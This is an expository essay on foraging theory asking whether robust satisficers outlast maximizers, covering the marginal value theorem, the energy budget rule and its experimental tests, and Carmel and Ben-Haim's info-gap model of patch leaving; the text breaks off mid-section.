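# Do robust satisficers outlast maximizers? Arguments from foraging and evolution

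## Maximizers, satisficers and the claim about survival

Foraging theory, a branch of behavioural ecology, studies what animals eat, where they look for food and how long they stay in one place before moving on. Since the 1970s most modellers in the field have treated the animal as a maximizer, which chooses the option with the highest expected intake. A few biologists and decision theorists argue instead that an animal with poor knowledge of its surroundings survives better if it makes sure of the food it needs, even when this means giving up a larger expected meal. On their view, natural selection should therefore favour animals that choose this way.

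An example with invented numbers shows the difference between maximizers and satisficers. A small bird on a winter evening needs 20 units of energy to live through the night, and it has an hour of light left, enough time to feed in only one of three places. It expects to find 24 units on the lawn below its perch, 30 in the hedge beside the lawn, and 60 in a wood across the valley. The flight to the wood would use 24 units, leaving 36.

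| Place | Expected food | Cost of flight | Expected net gain | Net gain if food is 30% below the estimate | Largest shortfall in food that still leaves 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 24 | 0 | 24 | 16.8 | 17% |
| Hedge | 30 | 0 | 30 | 21 | 33% |
| Wood | 60 | 24 | 36 | 18 | 27% |

A maximizer picks the option with the highest estimated intake or, if it can assign probabilities to the outcomes, the highest expected intake. A maximizing bird flies to the wood. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set requirement. All three places meet it on the bird's estimates, so a satisficing bird takes the first one it finds, which is the lawn. A robust satisficer picks the option that would still meet the requirement under the largest error in the estimates, so it goes to the hedge. The largest error an option can tolerate while still meeting the requirement is its robustness, which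 the last column of the table gives for each place.

If the estimates are right, all three birds live and the maximizer goes to roost with the most fat. If there is 30% less food everywhere than they expected, only the bird in the hedge survives the night. If there is half as much, all three die. The wood is a bad choice when food is 30% short because the flight uses 24 units of energy however little the bird finds there. If the flight used no energy, the wood would be both the richest choice and the most robust one, and the maximizer and the robust satisficer would both go there.

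### Currency, fitness and the survival threshold

Biologists use the word currency for the quantity that a model assumes an animal's behaviour maximizes. The ultimate currency is fitness, the long-run rate at which a type leaves descendants relative to its competitors, where a type is a group of animals sharing an inherited trait such as a feeding rule. Descendants can't be counted in a short period of observation, so modellers assume, as Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) explain, that animals steer by some stand-in for fitness. In most foraging models this is the long-term average net rate of energy intake. Economists and psychologists often infer what a person values from what the person chose. Foraging modellers instead choose the currency first, by reasoning about how food affects fitness, and then check whether the animal behaves accordingly.

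The survival threshold is the least energy an animal must gain in a period to stay alive. For the bird at dusk, it is 20 units. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) call it the critical gain, $G_{\min}$, in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*. In an intake-maximizing model, a unit of energy just below the threshold counts as much as a unit far above it, although the bird would die without the first and hardly miss the second.

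### The marginal value theorem

The best-known prediction about a maximizing forager concerns food that comes in patches, such as flowering bushes with bare ground between them. As the animal feeds, it uses up the patch and gets food more and more slowly, but it finds nothing on the way to the next patch. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when a maximizer should leave. His result, the marginal value theorem, is that intake is highest if the animal leaves a patch when the current rate of yield there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat. Stephens (2008) credits the theorem to both Charnov and Parker (1978).

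Suppose that every bush yields 12 units of energy in the first minute, then 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the minutes that follow, and that the flight between bushes takes two minutes. A bird that leaves after one minute gets 12 units every three minutes, or 4 a minute. If it stays two minutes, it gets 22 units every four minutes, or 5.5 a minute. The average reaches 6 after three minutes, stays there after four, and falls to about 5.7 after five. The bird's best average is therefore 6 units a minute, which it gets by leaving when the bush's yield has dropped to 6 a minute. If it stays longer, it earns less per minute than it could average by moving on. If the flight takes six minutes, the bird does best to leave after the fifth minute, with an average of about 3.6. A maximizer therefore stays longer in each patch when the patches are farther apart.

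For patches that are all alike, write $g(t)$ for the energy gained after $t$ minutes in a patch and $T$ for the travel time. The long-run rate is then $g(t)/(T+t)$, and it peaks at the time $t^*$ for which

$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{T+t^*}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the patch yields food at that moment, and the right side is the average rate for the habitat, including travel time. The time an animal actually spends before leaving is its patch residence time. Observers can time this and compare it with $t^*$, which is why so many field and laboratory tests of maximizing use patches.

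To follow the rule exactly, the animal would need to know the habitat average, which depends on patches it has not reached yet. As Carmel and Ben-Haim acknowledge, optimal foraging theorists assume only that animals have mechanisms that come close to the best strategy, not that they calculate it. The critics question how well such an animal does when the estimates it acts on are badly wrong.

### How satisficing reached biology

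The idea of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, a political scientist by training who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. He criticised the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows every option, can rank every outcome and works out which choice is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing power that "organisms, including man" actually have.

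Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided at what psychologists call the aspiration level. A man selling his house may decide that \$15,000 is acceptable and anything above it satisfactory. He would no doubt rather have \$25,000 than \$16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before he sees the next. Looking for a satisfactory outcome can also save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that from a position in the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations, while a player who looks only for clearly winning positions can get by with examining fewer than a hundred.

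Simon's paper also describes a stricter procedure, which is close to robust satisficing. The chooser defines a set of satisfactory outcomes and then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. A robust satisficer has no such option, because nobody knows how far off the estimates may be, so it chooses the option that guarantees a satisfactory outcome over the widest range of errors.

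In a 1956 follow-up paper, Simon asked how simple a set of choice mechanisms could be and still reproduce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. Later writers usually reduce his proposal to a stopping rule. In the version given in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007), the chooser stops searching at the first option that meets the aspiration level, raises that level after successes and lowers it after failures. A bird at dusk cannot adjust its survival threshold in this way, because the cold of the night determines how much energy it needs.

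Biologists were slow to take up satisficing. J. P. Myers proposed it as an alternative to optimal foraging in a 1983 commentary, and David Ward argued for it at greater length in the ecological journal *Oikos* in 1992 and 1993. Ward thought the lack of competing theories was a problem for optimal foraging theory. He suggested that animals short of time or information might get by on rules of thumb that are good enough.

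David Stephens and John Krebs objected in their 1986 textbook *Foraging Theory* that satisficing made no testable predictions. In *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, Nonacs and Dill (1993) raised the same objection against Ward. If satisficing means doing enough to survive and reproduce, they wrote, then every living organism satisfices and the word explains nothing. If it means feeding until some minimum is met, an observer can always say that an animal that turns down food has had enough. Parents would also be satisficing if they brought their young any amount of food that kept them from starving.

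Ward cited a study of ground squirrels in which 63% of the animals foraged optimally and the rest had lower reproductive success. He counted this against optimization because selection had not made the optimal behaviour universal. Nonacs and Dill asked whether he would still call it satisficing if the share rose to 99%. They said that an account cannot be refuted if it holds as long as a single animal falls short of the optimum.

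The other example came from Nonacs and Dill's own experiments with the ant *Lasius pallitarsis*. Colonies grew about as well on a half-strength liquid diet as on the full-strength one, and Ward inferred that the ants could satisfice by treating the two as equal. But when offered two patches that differed only in concentration, the colonies consistently preferred the richer one. When the richer patch was also more dangerous, expected colony growth accounted for their choices, while energy intake and the avoidance of deaths did not. Nonacs and Dill could therefore reject two optimization models and keep a third, which is the kind of test they wanted a theory to allow. They also held that any version of satisficing precise enough to test would turn out to be optimization under another name.

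Callebaut thought the charge of untestability needed qualifying, because optimization models often have many adjustable parameters, and such models can be made to fit almost any data. Still, Carmel and Ben-Haim conceded that nobody had turned Ward's hypothesis into a mathematical model with predictions that could prove wrong. They set out to build one using info-gap decision theory, a method Ben-Haim had developed for choosing under severe uncertainty. An info-gap model represents uncertainty as ever-larger sets of possible values around an estimate, without assigning them probabilities. For a forager deciding whether to leave a patch, the model predicts residence times that observers can compare with those predicted by the marginal value theorem.

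### The argument in four premises

Carmel and Ben-Haim argue for the value of robustness in three steps. An animal needs enough energy to survive; a more reliable way of getting enough is better than a less reliable one; so the best rule for choosing a patch is to make getting enough as reliable as possible. These steps concern a single animal's choice, and the wider claim that selection will lead most animals to choose this way needs some further assumptions. Later sections test each premise.

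1. Survival needs a minimum intake, and not the highest intake.
2. The animal's estimates of what each option will yield may be wrong by an unknown amount.
3. The option most robust to that error is the one most likely to reach the minimum.
4. Selection favours what survives.

The conclusion is that robust satisficers outcompete maximizers.

The first premise sets a threshold of energy gain that the animal either meets or misses. Carmel and Ben-Haim write that a maximal gain "may be desirable, but need not be mandatory". If several options meet the threshold, the animal can choose among them on other grounds, such as reliability. It could not do so if survival improved steadily with every extra unit of energy.

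They base the second premise on the forager's situation. The yield of its current patch depends on how much food remains and which competitors turn up. Its estimate for other patches is an average from its own past and its ancestors', and the future may not resemble either. They follow the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the chances are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. On their account, the forager has a best estimate but no idea how far off it is, and no probabilities to average over. The maximizer therefore can't solve the problem by taking the likely errors into account.

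The third premise connects the threshold to the uncertainty. Carmel and Ben-Haim treat robustness as a measure of the animal's confidence that it will survive. The bird in the hedge can misjudge its food by up to a third and still live, while the bird in the wood can misjudge it by little more than a quarter, so on this view the hedge is safer.

The fourth premise extends the argument from one night to many generations. A bird that dies in winter raises no chicks in spring, and if birds inherit their way of choosing, the lineages that choose more safely lose fewer members each winter. Carmel and Ben-Haim state that robustness has fitness value. They also cite Darwin's observation that species arriving from abroad can displace successful natives. Simon had concluded from this that evolutionary success means having an advantage over rivals and does not require perfection. Carmel and Ben-Haim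 go further and interpret "don't optimize, just beat the competition" as a satisficing strategy.

They agree that more energy is better than less, even above the threshold, but hold that a good decision trades some of it for robustness. The two kinds of forager sometimes make the same choice. If the bird at dusk needs 28 units instead of 20, it can tolerate a shortfall of only about 7% at the hedge but about 13% at the wood, so the robust satisficer crosses the valley, as the maximizer does.

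## Choosing food sources when there is a minimum to reach

The argument's first premise is that an animal needs enough food, not the most food it can get. This premise is easiest to examine when the animal knows the odds of every outcome, because errors in its estimates can't affect its choice. For example, a bird with one feeding trip left before dark might have to choose between a site that always holds three seeds and one that holds six seeds on half of all visits and none on the other half. Both sites yield three seeds on average, so a maximizer has no reason to prefer either. Biologists have offered many species this kind of choice, and Bateson (2002) reports in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* that most of the animals prefer one option or the other.

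If the bird needs two seeds to live until morning, it always survives at the steady site but only half the time at the variable one. If it needs five, it always dies at the steady site but still survives half the time at the variable one. The better site therefore depends on how many seeds the bird needs.

A bird that must reach a minimum should sometimes choose the site with the lower average. Suppose lucky visits to the variable site bring ten seeds, for an average of five. A maximizer goes there however many seeds it needs, but a bird that needs two should take the three it can be sure of. Now suppose lucky visits bring only five seeds, for an average of 2.5. A maximizer takes the steady three, but a bird that needs five should choose the variable site, because three seeds are not enough.

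A threshold-seeker picks the option with the best chance of reaching its survival threshold. It has to know the odds, unlike a robust satisficer, which guards against errors of unknown size. It chooses the safe option when that is enough to survive and gambles when only a gamble can save it. An animal that seeks only enough food may therefore take bigger gambles than one that seeks as much as possible, so satisficing is not the same as caution.

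### The energy budget rule

In 1981 David Stephens turned this reasoning into a model of a small bird in winter. The bird can feed only by day, and it dies unless its reserves at dusk exceed a critical level. It has two food sources with the same average yield, but one varies more than the other. Stephens showed that the bird should use the less variable source if it expects to end the day above the critical level (a positive energy budget) and the more variable source if it expects to end below it (a negative energy budget). Biologists call this the energy budget rule.

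A bird's expected reserves at dusk are its present reserves plus its average gain per hour times the hours left. A bird that holds 8 units and gains 2 an hour on average can expect to have 18 at dusk if five hours remain, and 22 if seven remain. If it needs 20 units, it should choose the more variable food source in the first case and the steadier one in the second.

The rule follows from a short calculation. A day's food is the sum of many small finds, so Stephens assumed that reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write $\mu$ for their mean, $\sigma$ for their standard deviation (how widely they spread around the mean) and $R$ for the need. The z-score measures how far the need lies above the mean, in standard deviations:

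$$z = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The bird's chance of surviving the night is $1-\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Because $\Phi$ rises with $z$, the source with the lowest z-score gives the best chance. If the mean stays the same and the spread changes, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{\mu-R}{\sigma^2}.$$

A wider spread raises the z-score and lowers the bird's chance of survival when the mean exceeds the need, and does the opposite when the mean falls short of it.

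The z-score can also rank sources with different means. Suppose source A averages 25 units a day with a standard deviation of 5, and source B averages 30 with a standard deviation of 15. A maximizer chooses B. For a bird that needs 20 units, the z-score is −1 for A and about −0.67 for B, so the bird survives about 84% of nights on A and 75% on B. If the nights are independent, its chance of lasting ten nights is about 18% on A and 5% on B, more than three times as high on the source with the lower average.

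| Need | Nights survived on A (mean 25, deviation 5) | Nights survived on B (mean 30, deviation 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 75% |
| 22.5 | 69% | 69% |
| 24 | 58% | 66% |
| 30 | 16% | 50% |

B becomes a better choice than A at a need of 22.5, although A's average is still higher than that. The rule of playing safe when the average is above the need and gambling when it is below holds only for sources with equal averages. When the averages differ, the bird has to compare z-scores.

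### Two meanings of risk aversion

Biologists who study these choices use "risk" to mean variance. They call an animal risk-averse if it prefers the less variable of two options with the same average, and risk-prone if it prefers the more variable one. In ordinary speech, risk means the chance that something bad will happen. Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, points out that the two meanings conflict in the energy budget rule. A bird that needs five seeds is less likely to die at the variable site, so biologists would call it risk-prone for choosing the site that is less risky in the ordinary sense.

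Decision theorists also connect risk with variation, but they call a person risk-averse if she would rather have a sum of money for certain than a lottery with the same expected value. They usually represent this with a utility function in which each extra euro is worth less to her than the one before. Such a person does not always prefer the option with the lower variance, because a result above the average adds as much to the variance as one equally far below it.

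Autzen explains that economists generally take people's attitudes to variation as given, whereas in the energy budget rule a bird's attitude to variation follows from its aim of staying alive, the time of day and the amount of food available. The same bird can be risk-averse at noon and risk-prone at dusk without any change in that aim. A biologist who calls a junco risk-averse may therefore be describing its energy budget rather than its temperament.

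An animal that accepts a gamble is not necessarily risk-prone. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) gives the example of wolves that could choose between a pellet of dry food and a gamble that gave them either their favourite food or a stone. The wolves chose the gamble, but they may simply have liked the favourite food enough to make the gamble worth more on average.

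Some psychologists have described risk-sensitive foraging as a form of satisficing. Houston and Rosenström reject this, because most of the models assume that the animal maximizes its reproductive value, meaning its expected contribution to future generations. In Stephens's model this value is zero below the critical level and constant above it. The bird has no use for food beyond that level, but it still picks the source most likely to get it there. Nonacs and Dill's prediction that any precise version of satisficing would turn out to be optimization is correct here, because the bird maximizes its chance of survival, whereas the maximizer in the earlier examples maximizes its food intake.

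### Why the threshold is rarely so sharp

Stephens's model covers a single night. If a bird must survive several, food above tonight's need can keep it alive tomorrow. Suppose a bird needs two seeds on each of two nights and keeps any it doesn't use. There is an even chance that a storm will leave it without food tomorrow, and if there is no storm, it will find plenty. With two or three seeds today, it survives both nights half the time. With four, it always does. If one site offers three seeds for certain and another offers two or four with equal chance, the bird will survive tonight at either site. Its chance of surviving both nights is 50% at the steady site and 75% at the variable one, so it should choose the variable site even though the steady one meets tonight's need.

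Houston and Rosenström explain that as the number of days ahead grows, the step in the bird's value function turns into a curve on which extra food always helps, though by less and less. Even within a single day, the function becomes a step only at dusk. At noon it rises smoothly with the bird's reserves, because a bird below the critical level still has time to reach it. The first premise is therefore most accurate for an animal about to face one dangerous night, and less accurate for one with a long winter ahead. An animal that could use surplus food to breed has a further reason to want more than the minimum.

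In the original model, the bird also has to stay with its choice all day. Critics objected in 1983 that gambling would then be very rare, because it helps only when the bird is more likely than not to die that day. Gambling gives the bird a better chance of survival if it can switch during the day. Suppose it has two visits left and needs eight seeds, and each visit offers either three seeds for certain or an equal chance of six or nothing. If it must gamble on both visits, it survives only by winning twice, which happens a quarter of the time. If it can switch, it should gamble first and take the certain three after a win, which lets it survive half the time.

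Other changes to the model favour caution. A shrew can starve while it is feeding, well before nightfall. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a model in which an animal must keep its reserves above a lethal limit at all times. If the animal gains energy on average, it should always choose the less variable food. When the model includes both this danger and the need to survive the night, the more variable food is the better choice only near dusk, and only for an animal whose reserves are below what it needs for the night.

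Each of these models makes its own predictions, and Kacelnik and Bateson see this as a weakness of the theory. If an experiment contradicts a prediction, a defender can always reply that the biologist tested the wrong model. Critics of satisficing made much the same complaint about Ward's hypothesis. Kacelnik and Bateson think the energy budget rule is the best test of the theory, because no other theory they know of predicts that an animal's energy budget will change its preference.

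### The experiments on juncos

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published the first direct test in 1980, using yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds. The same birds preferred a constant reward when they could expect enough food for the day and a variable one when they could not.

*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) gives a fuller account of a second test, on four birds of a related species. Caraco first found that a 19-gram junco, kept at 10°C with ten hours of light, ate about 765 millet seeds a day to hold its weight. It ate 163 of these in the first 90 minutes, so it still needed 602. In the rich treatment, he then withheld food for one hour and gave the bird 120 seeds an hour, enough for 900 by the end of the day. In the poor treatment, he withheld food for four hours and gave 60 an hour, enough for 270.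 A middle treatment supplied about 585, close to the 602 it needed.

One feeding station always gave the same number of seeds. The other gave one of two numbers with equal chance, and its average was the same. Each bird made 24 visits to learn what the stations offered, then chose freely 25 times. Caraco recorded a preference if the bird chose one station at least 18 of those 25 times.

| Energy budget | Experiments | Preferred the constant station | Preferred the variable station | No clear preference |
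|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The birds switched as the rule predicts, but gambling couldn't have helped them in the aviary. Kacelnik and Bateson point out that Caraco kept each bird's intake at the set rate by making the wait after each reward proportional to the reward's size. A junco that got six seeds waited longer for its next chance than one that got two. By dusk, a lucky bird would have had about as much food as an unlucky one, and in the poor treatment either would have received less than half of the 602 seeds it still needed after its first 90 minutes of feeding. The juncos may have been following a rule that helps in the wild, such as gambling when hungry.

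The waits varied along with the rewards, so the birds may also have been responding to the waits. Animals of many species almost always prefer a variable delay to a fixed one with the same average. Each seed meant a minute of waiting at 60 seeds an hour and half a minute at 120, so the waits varied more in the poor treatment, where the rule predicts that the birds will gamble.

In 1990 Caraco and other colleagues removed this problem by changing the temperature instead of the food. They tested yellow-eyed juncos at 1°C, when the average reward was too small to maintain a bird's weight, and at 19°C, when it was enough. The birds chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Bateson reports the choice as three seeds against either none or six, while Kacelnik and Bateson report it as four against either one or seven. The birds chose the variable option about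 60% of the time in the cold and 37% in the warm. Bateson calls this the clearest demonstration that energy budgets affect preference. The shift is in the direction the rule predicts, but a bird that followed the rule exactly would have chosen the variable option every time in the cold and never in the warm.

### Results for other animals

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including bees, fish, birds and mammals. In 24 of these studies, the experimenters changed the animals' energy or water budgets. Among the experiments that varied the amount of food, 14 found some shift towards the variable option when budgets fell, but only eight found a full switch from clearly preferring one option to clearly preferring the other. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true evidence for a shift was even weaker, because journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no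 effect.

In one supporting study, Cartar added sugar solution to the reserves of bumblebee colonies, or removed it, and then watched workers choose between two wild flowers, seablush and dwarf huckleberry, whose nectar rewards differ in how much they vary. Workers from well-stocked colonies had no preference, while those from depleted colonies preferred the flower with more variable nectar. By contrast, Bateson and others tried twice to change starlings' preferences by changing their food intake, and failed both times.

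Body size may explain part of the difference. Among birds, Kacelnik and Bateson found that small species were more likely to switch as predicted. A small songbird carries little fat and can starve in one cold night, while a pigeon can live for long periods at 75 to 80% of its normal weight. We would expect this pattern if the first premise held for animals close to starvation and mattered less for others. The evidence is weak, however, because all the experiments on variable delays used larger birds, such as pigeons, jays and starlings. Those birds may have failed to switch because of their size or because the experimenters varied the delay instead of the amount.

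The rule had less support in Kacelnik and El Mouden's 2013 review of the literature, where only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch and the share of failures had risen over the years. Houston and Rosenström add that the "predicted switch" in these studies is the one the experimenters expected, which may not be the best response to the conditions the species evolved in. Even so, they think the evidence against the rule is stronger than the objections to its logic. They conclude that there is still no simple general account of how animals respond to variation.

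In an experiment reported in 2016, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh split the roots of each pea plant between two pots with the same average nutrient level, constant in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more root in the variable pot when the average was low and more in the constant pot when it was high, as the energy budget rule predicts. They cautioned that the way roots respond to nitrogen might produce this pattern without any adaptation to variance. If so, an organism can match the rule without having evolved to reach a minimum, which weakens the positive results for animals too.

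### Explanations for the failures

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend the energy budget rule by asking how much an animal's chance of survival falls when it breaks the rule. Suppose a bird needs 20 units a night and can choose between a constant source and a variable one with a standard deviation of 5. If both sources average 21 units, the bird always survives on the constant source but survives only 58% of nights on the variable one, a difference of 42 percentage points. The difference falls to 16 points if both average 25, and to about a tenth of a point if both average 35. It is also tiny far below the need, because a bird that expects only 5 units will almost certainly die whichever source it chooses. Natural selection can therefore shape the choice strongly near the threshold but hardly at all far from it. Lim and colleagues call this the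 gradual budget rule, and they argue that indifference, or even the "wrong" preference, does not count against the theory when the animal is far from its threshold.

The argument is sound, but it makes the rule harder to refute. To know whether a failed experiment counts against it, one must know the animal's need, its expected intake and how much that intake varies, and these are difficult to measure. Caraco's juncos also fit the gradual rule poorly. Their preferences were strongest when they were far above or below their need, where the choice should matter least, and they usually had no clear preference near balance, where it should matter most. A defender could reply that a bird so close to balance cannot tell whether it is above or below its need.

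Kacelnik and El Mouden prefer an explanation based on memory, called scalar utility theory. An animal remembers large amounts of food less precisely than small ones, with an error that grows in proportion to the amount. In the simplest version, it recalls one sample of each option and picks the larger. Suppose it chooses between a constant five seeds and an equal chance of three or seven, and its memory error is 30% of the amount, as researchers have estimated for starlings. It will recall five as more than three about 87% of the time, but seven as more than five only about 78% of the time. It therefore chooses the constant option about 55% of the time, however hungry it is. On this theory, the animal's mild dislike of variation is a by-product of memory, unrelated to survival.

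This theory has a poor record as well. Lim and colleagues found that only eight of the same 35 studies reported consistent risk aversion, while ten fit the energy budget rule. Houston and Rosenström point out that when the variable option has two equally likely amounts, the theory always predicts a preference for the constant option. Experimenters have found the opposite in pigeons, rats, Siberian jays, several species of monkey and ape, and people.

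The order of an animal's choices is a better test of the energy budget rule than their average. If a bird that is below its need gambles and loses, it is even further below and has more reason to gamble again, so the rule never predicts that it will return to the constant option after a loss. But many animals do leave an option that has just given a poor result. Researchers have seen monkeys stay with a choice after a win and switch after a loss, and people commonly do the same. Houston and Rosenström want experimenters to report whole sequences of choices, because averages over many trials can hide such patterns.

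Kacelnik and El Mouden also blamed the theory's assumption that the animals know the odds. Kacelnik and Bateson calculate that when two outcomes are equally likely, an animal needs about 96 visits to be 95% confident that its estimate of the odds is within ten percentage points of the truth. In the 1990 experiment, a junco that always chose the constant option in its free trials would have visited the variable one only 24 times in three days. Many of the birds behaved much the same on all three days, which suggests that they had settled on a preference after eight visits to the variable option on the first day. McNamara showed in 1996 that uncertainty about the odds generally makes gambling less likely to be an animal's best choice.

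## The robust-satisficing model of when to leave a patch

In the models behind the energy budget rule, the bird knows how likely each outcome is. The forager in Carmel and Ben-Haim's 2005 model does not know these probabilities and has only uncertain estimates of what each patch will yield. It must choose between continuing to feed where it is and travelling to another patch, the decision that the marginal value theorem describes for a maximizer.

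### Staying or moving

Suppose the forager has $t$ minutes left to feed. Its current patch yields $g_0$ units of energy a minute, other patches yield $g_1$ a minute on average, and the journey to the next patch uses $c$ units. Carmel and Ben-Haim assume that the journey takes very little time compared with $t$, so they count only the energy it uses. The forager gains $g_0t$ if it stays and $g_1t-c$ if it moves.

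It does not know the true rates, only the estimates $\tilde g_0$ and $\tilde g_1$ (the tilde marks an estimate). A maximizer acts on the estimates and moves when

$$\tilde g_0t < \tilde g_1t-c.$$

Carmel and Ben-Haim use this inequality as their version of the marginal value theorem. The maximizer leaves once the current patch has fallen so far below the average that moving would more than make up for the losses from the journey in the time that remains.

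Suppose a bird expects to gain 1 unit a minute where it is and 1.5 elsewhere, would use 10 units on the journey, and has 100 minutes left to feed. It expects 100 units if it stays and 140 if it moves, so a maximizer moves. The extra half unit a minute would make up for the journey in 20 minutes, so a maximizer would move whenever it had more than 20 minutes left.

If the bird must gain at least 50 units, both options are good enough according to the estimates, so a robust satisficer compares how much error in those estimates each option can tolerate.

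### How the model measures robustness

To make this comparison, Carmel and Ben-Haim write their info-gap model as a family of sets, one for each size of error $\alpha$:

$$U(\alpha)=\left\{(g_0,g_1):\ \left|\frac{g_i-\tilde g_i}{\tilde g_i}\right|\le\alpha,\ i=0,1\right\},\qquad \alpha\ge 0.$$

The set for $\alpha=0.2$ contains every pair of rates within 20% of the estimates. For the bird, these are rates from 0.8 to 1.2 units a minute in the current patch and from 1.2 to 1.8 elsewhere. The set for $\alpha=0.5$ contains all of those pairs and more. The forager does not know how large $\alpha$ must be for the set to include the true rates. Because there is no largest set, the forager has no worst case to prepare for.

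In these terms, the robustness of an option $s$ (staying or moving) is

$$\hat\alpha(s,G_{\min})=\max\left\{\alpha:\ \min_{g\in U(\alpha)}G(s,g)\ \ge\ G_{\min}\right\}.$$

Here $G(s,g)$ is the gain from option $s$ when the true rates are $g$. The robustness of an option is the largest error $\alpha$ for which the lowest gain that any rates in its set would produce still covers the need. An option that misses the need even when the estimates are right has a robustness of zero.

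The lowest gain from staying occurs when the current patch yields a fraction $\alpha$ less than the estimate, which leaves $(1-\alpha)\tilde g_0t$. The lowest gain from moving is $(1-\alpha)\tilde g_1t-c$. Setting each of these equal to the need and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\hat\alpha(\text{stay})=1-\frac{G_{\min}}{\tilde g_0t},\qquad \hat\alpha(\text{move})=1-\frac{G_{\min}+c}{\tilde g_1t}.$$

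If the bird needs 10 units, the robustness is 0.90 for staying and about 0.87 for moving. The current patch could yield 90% less than expected and still supply the 10 units. A bird that moves has to find 20 units, because the journey uses 10, so the other patches could yield only about 87% less than expected. The robust satisficer therefore stays, although it expects 40 fewer units than if it moved. If the bird needs 50 units, the robustness is 0.50 for staying and 0.60 for moving, so the robust satisficer moves, as the maximizer does.

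The gains in the table below show why the choice depends on the need.

| Shortfall in food, in both places | Gain from staying | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 140 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 85% | 15 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |

The mover starts with the larger expected gain, but it loses more with each percentage point of shortfall, and the journey costs 10 units however little food there is. The two options are equal when food is 80% short. The need at which they are equally robust is

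$$G_\times=\frac{c\,\tilde g_0}{\tilde g_1-\tilde g_0},$$

which is 20 units in the example. Staying is more robust below this need, and moving is more robust above it.

The table also links the model to an older method, which assumes an error of a certain size and takes the option with the best worst case. A bird that prepared for errors of up to 50% would move, and one that prepared for errors of up to 85% would stay. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares methods for deciding how many animals to test, proves that under mild conditions the info-gap choice is the same as a worst-case choice for an error of a suitable size. For the forager, that size depends on how much food it needs. A robust satisficer that needs 50 units makes the same choice as a worst-case chooser that allows for up to 60% less food, while for one that needs only 10 units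 the figure is 90%. The figure is higher for the lower need because only a more severe shortage would leave that animal without enough food.

If the bird needs 150 units, neither option is estimated to provide enough. Both have a robustness of zero, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one. A threshold-seeker would gamble. *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) lists a separate criterion, opportune windfalling, which selects the option that needs the smallest favourable error to reach a hoped-for gain. By that criterion the bird should move, because the other patches would have to be only about 7% better than estimated to yield 150 units, while the current patch would have to be 50% better.

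### When the two kinds of forager choose differently

According to Carmel and Ben-Haim, the maximizer and the robust satisficer make different choices only when three conditions hold together:

- The forager estimates that its current patch yields less than the average for other patches.
- It has more time left than the journey needs to pay for itself, which is $c/(\tilde g_1-\tilde g_0)$ minutes.
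- Its need is low, meaning below $G_\times$.

If the current patch is better than average, or if little time remains, both foragers stay. If the need is above $G_\times$ and moving can still meet it, both move. When all three conditions hold, the maximizer moves and the robust satisficer stays.

This gives satisficing the testable prediction its critics had asked for. Carmel and Ben-Haim would reject their own model if, under these conditions, animals left patches at or before the time the marginal value theorem predicts. They would reject the theorem if animals stayed longer than it predicts under these conditions but not under others. They thought the conditions might be very common in nature, and concluded from 26 published studies that most animals stay longer than maximizers would, although they could not measure the animals' needs.

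To predict a residence time, the forager has to repeat the comparison as the patch runs down. By the two robustness formulas, moving becomes more robust than staying once

$$\tilde g_0<\tilde g_1\,\frac{G_{\min}}{G_{\min}+c}.$$

Suppose the yield of the bird's patch starts at 1.5 units a minute and falls by 0.05 each minute, and the bird always has about 100 minutes left. A maximizer leaves when the yield falls to 1.4, after two minutes. A robust satisficer that needs 50 units leaves at 1.25, after five minutes, and one that needs 10 leaves at 0.75, after fifteen. The robust satisficer always leaves later than the maximizer, but much later only if it needs little compared with what it loses by travelling.

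### How narrow the disagreement is

When the bird needs 10 units, staying gives up 40 of the 140 units it could expect and raises its robustness by about three percentage points. If both places fall short by the same percentage, the choice affects its survival only when the shortfall is between about 87% and 90%. The bird survives either way if the shortfall is smaller and dies either way if it is larger. Carmel and Ben-Haim say that the animal trades energy against robustness, but their selection rule compares only the robustness of the options at a given need, so any gain in robustness, however small, outweighs any amount of food.

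In this example, staying is never much more robust than moving. Its lead is largest, at about seven percentage points, when the need is close to zero. At a need of 100 units, moving leads by 27 points.

The need must also be small relative to the travel cost. If other patches are 1.5 times as rich as the current one, $G_\times$ is twice the travel cost. If they are twice as rich, it equals the travel cost, and if they are three times as rich, it is half the travel cost. The disagreement therefore shrinks as the benefit of moving grows. An animal that moves between patches dozens of times a day probably uses only a small part of its daily need on each journey, so its remaining need would rarely be this low until it had eaten most of its food for the day.

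The time left matters as well. In the example, $G_\times$ is 20 units however much time remains, but its importance changes.

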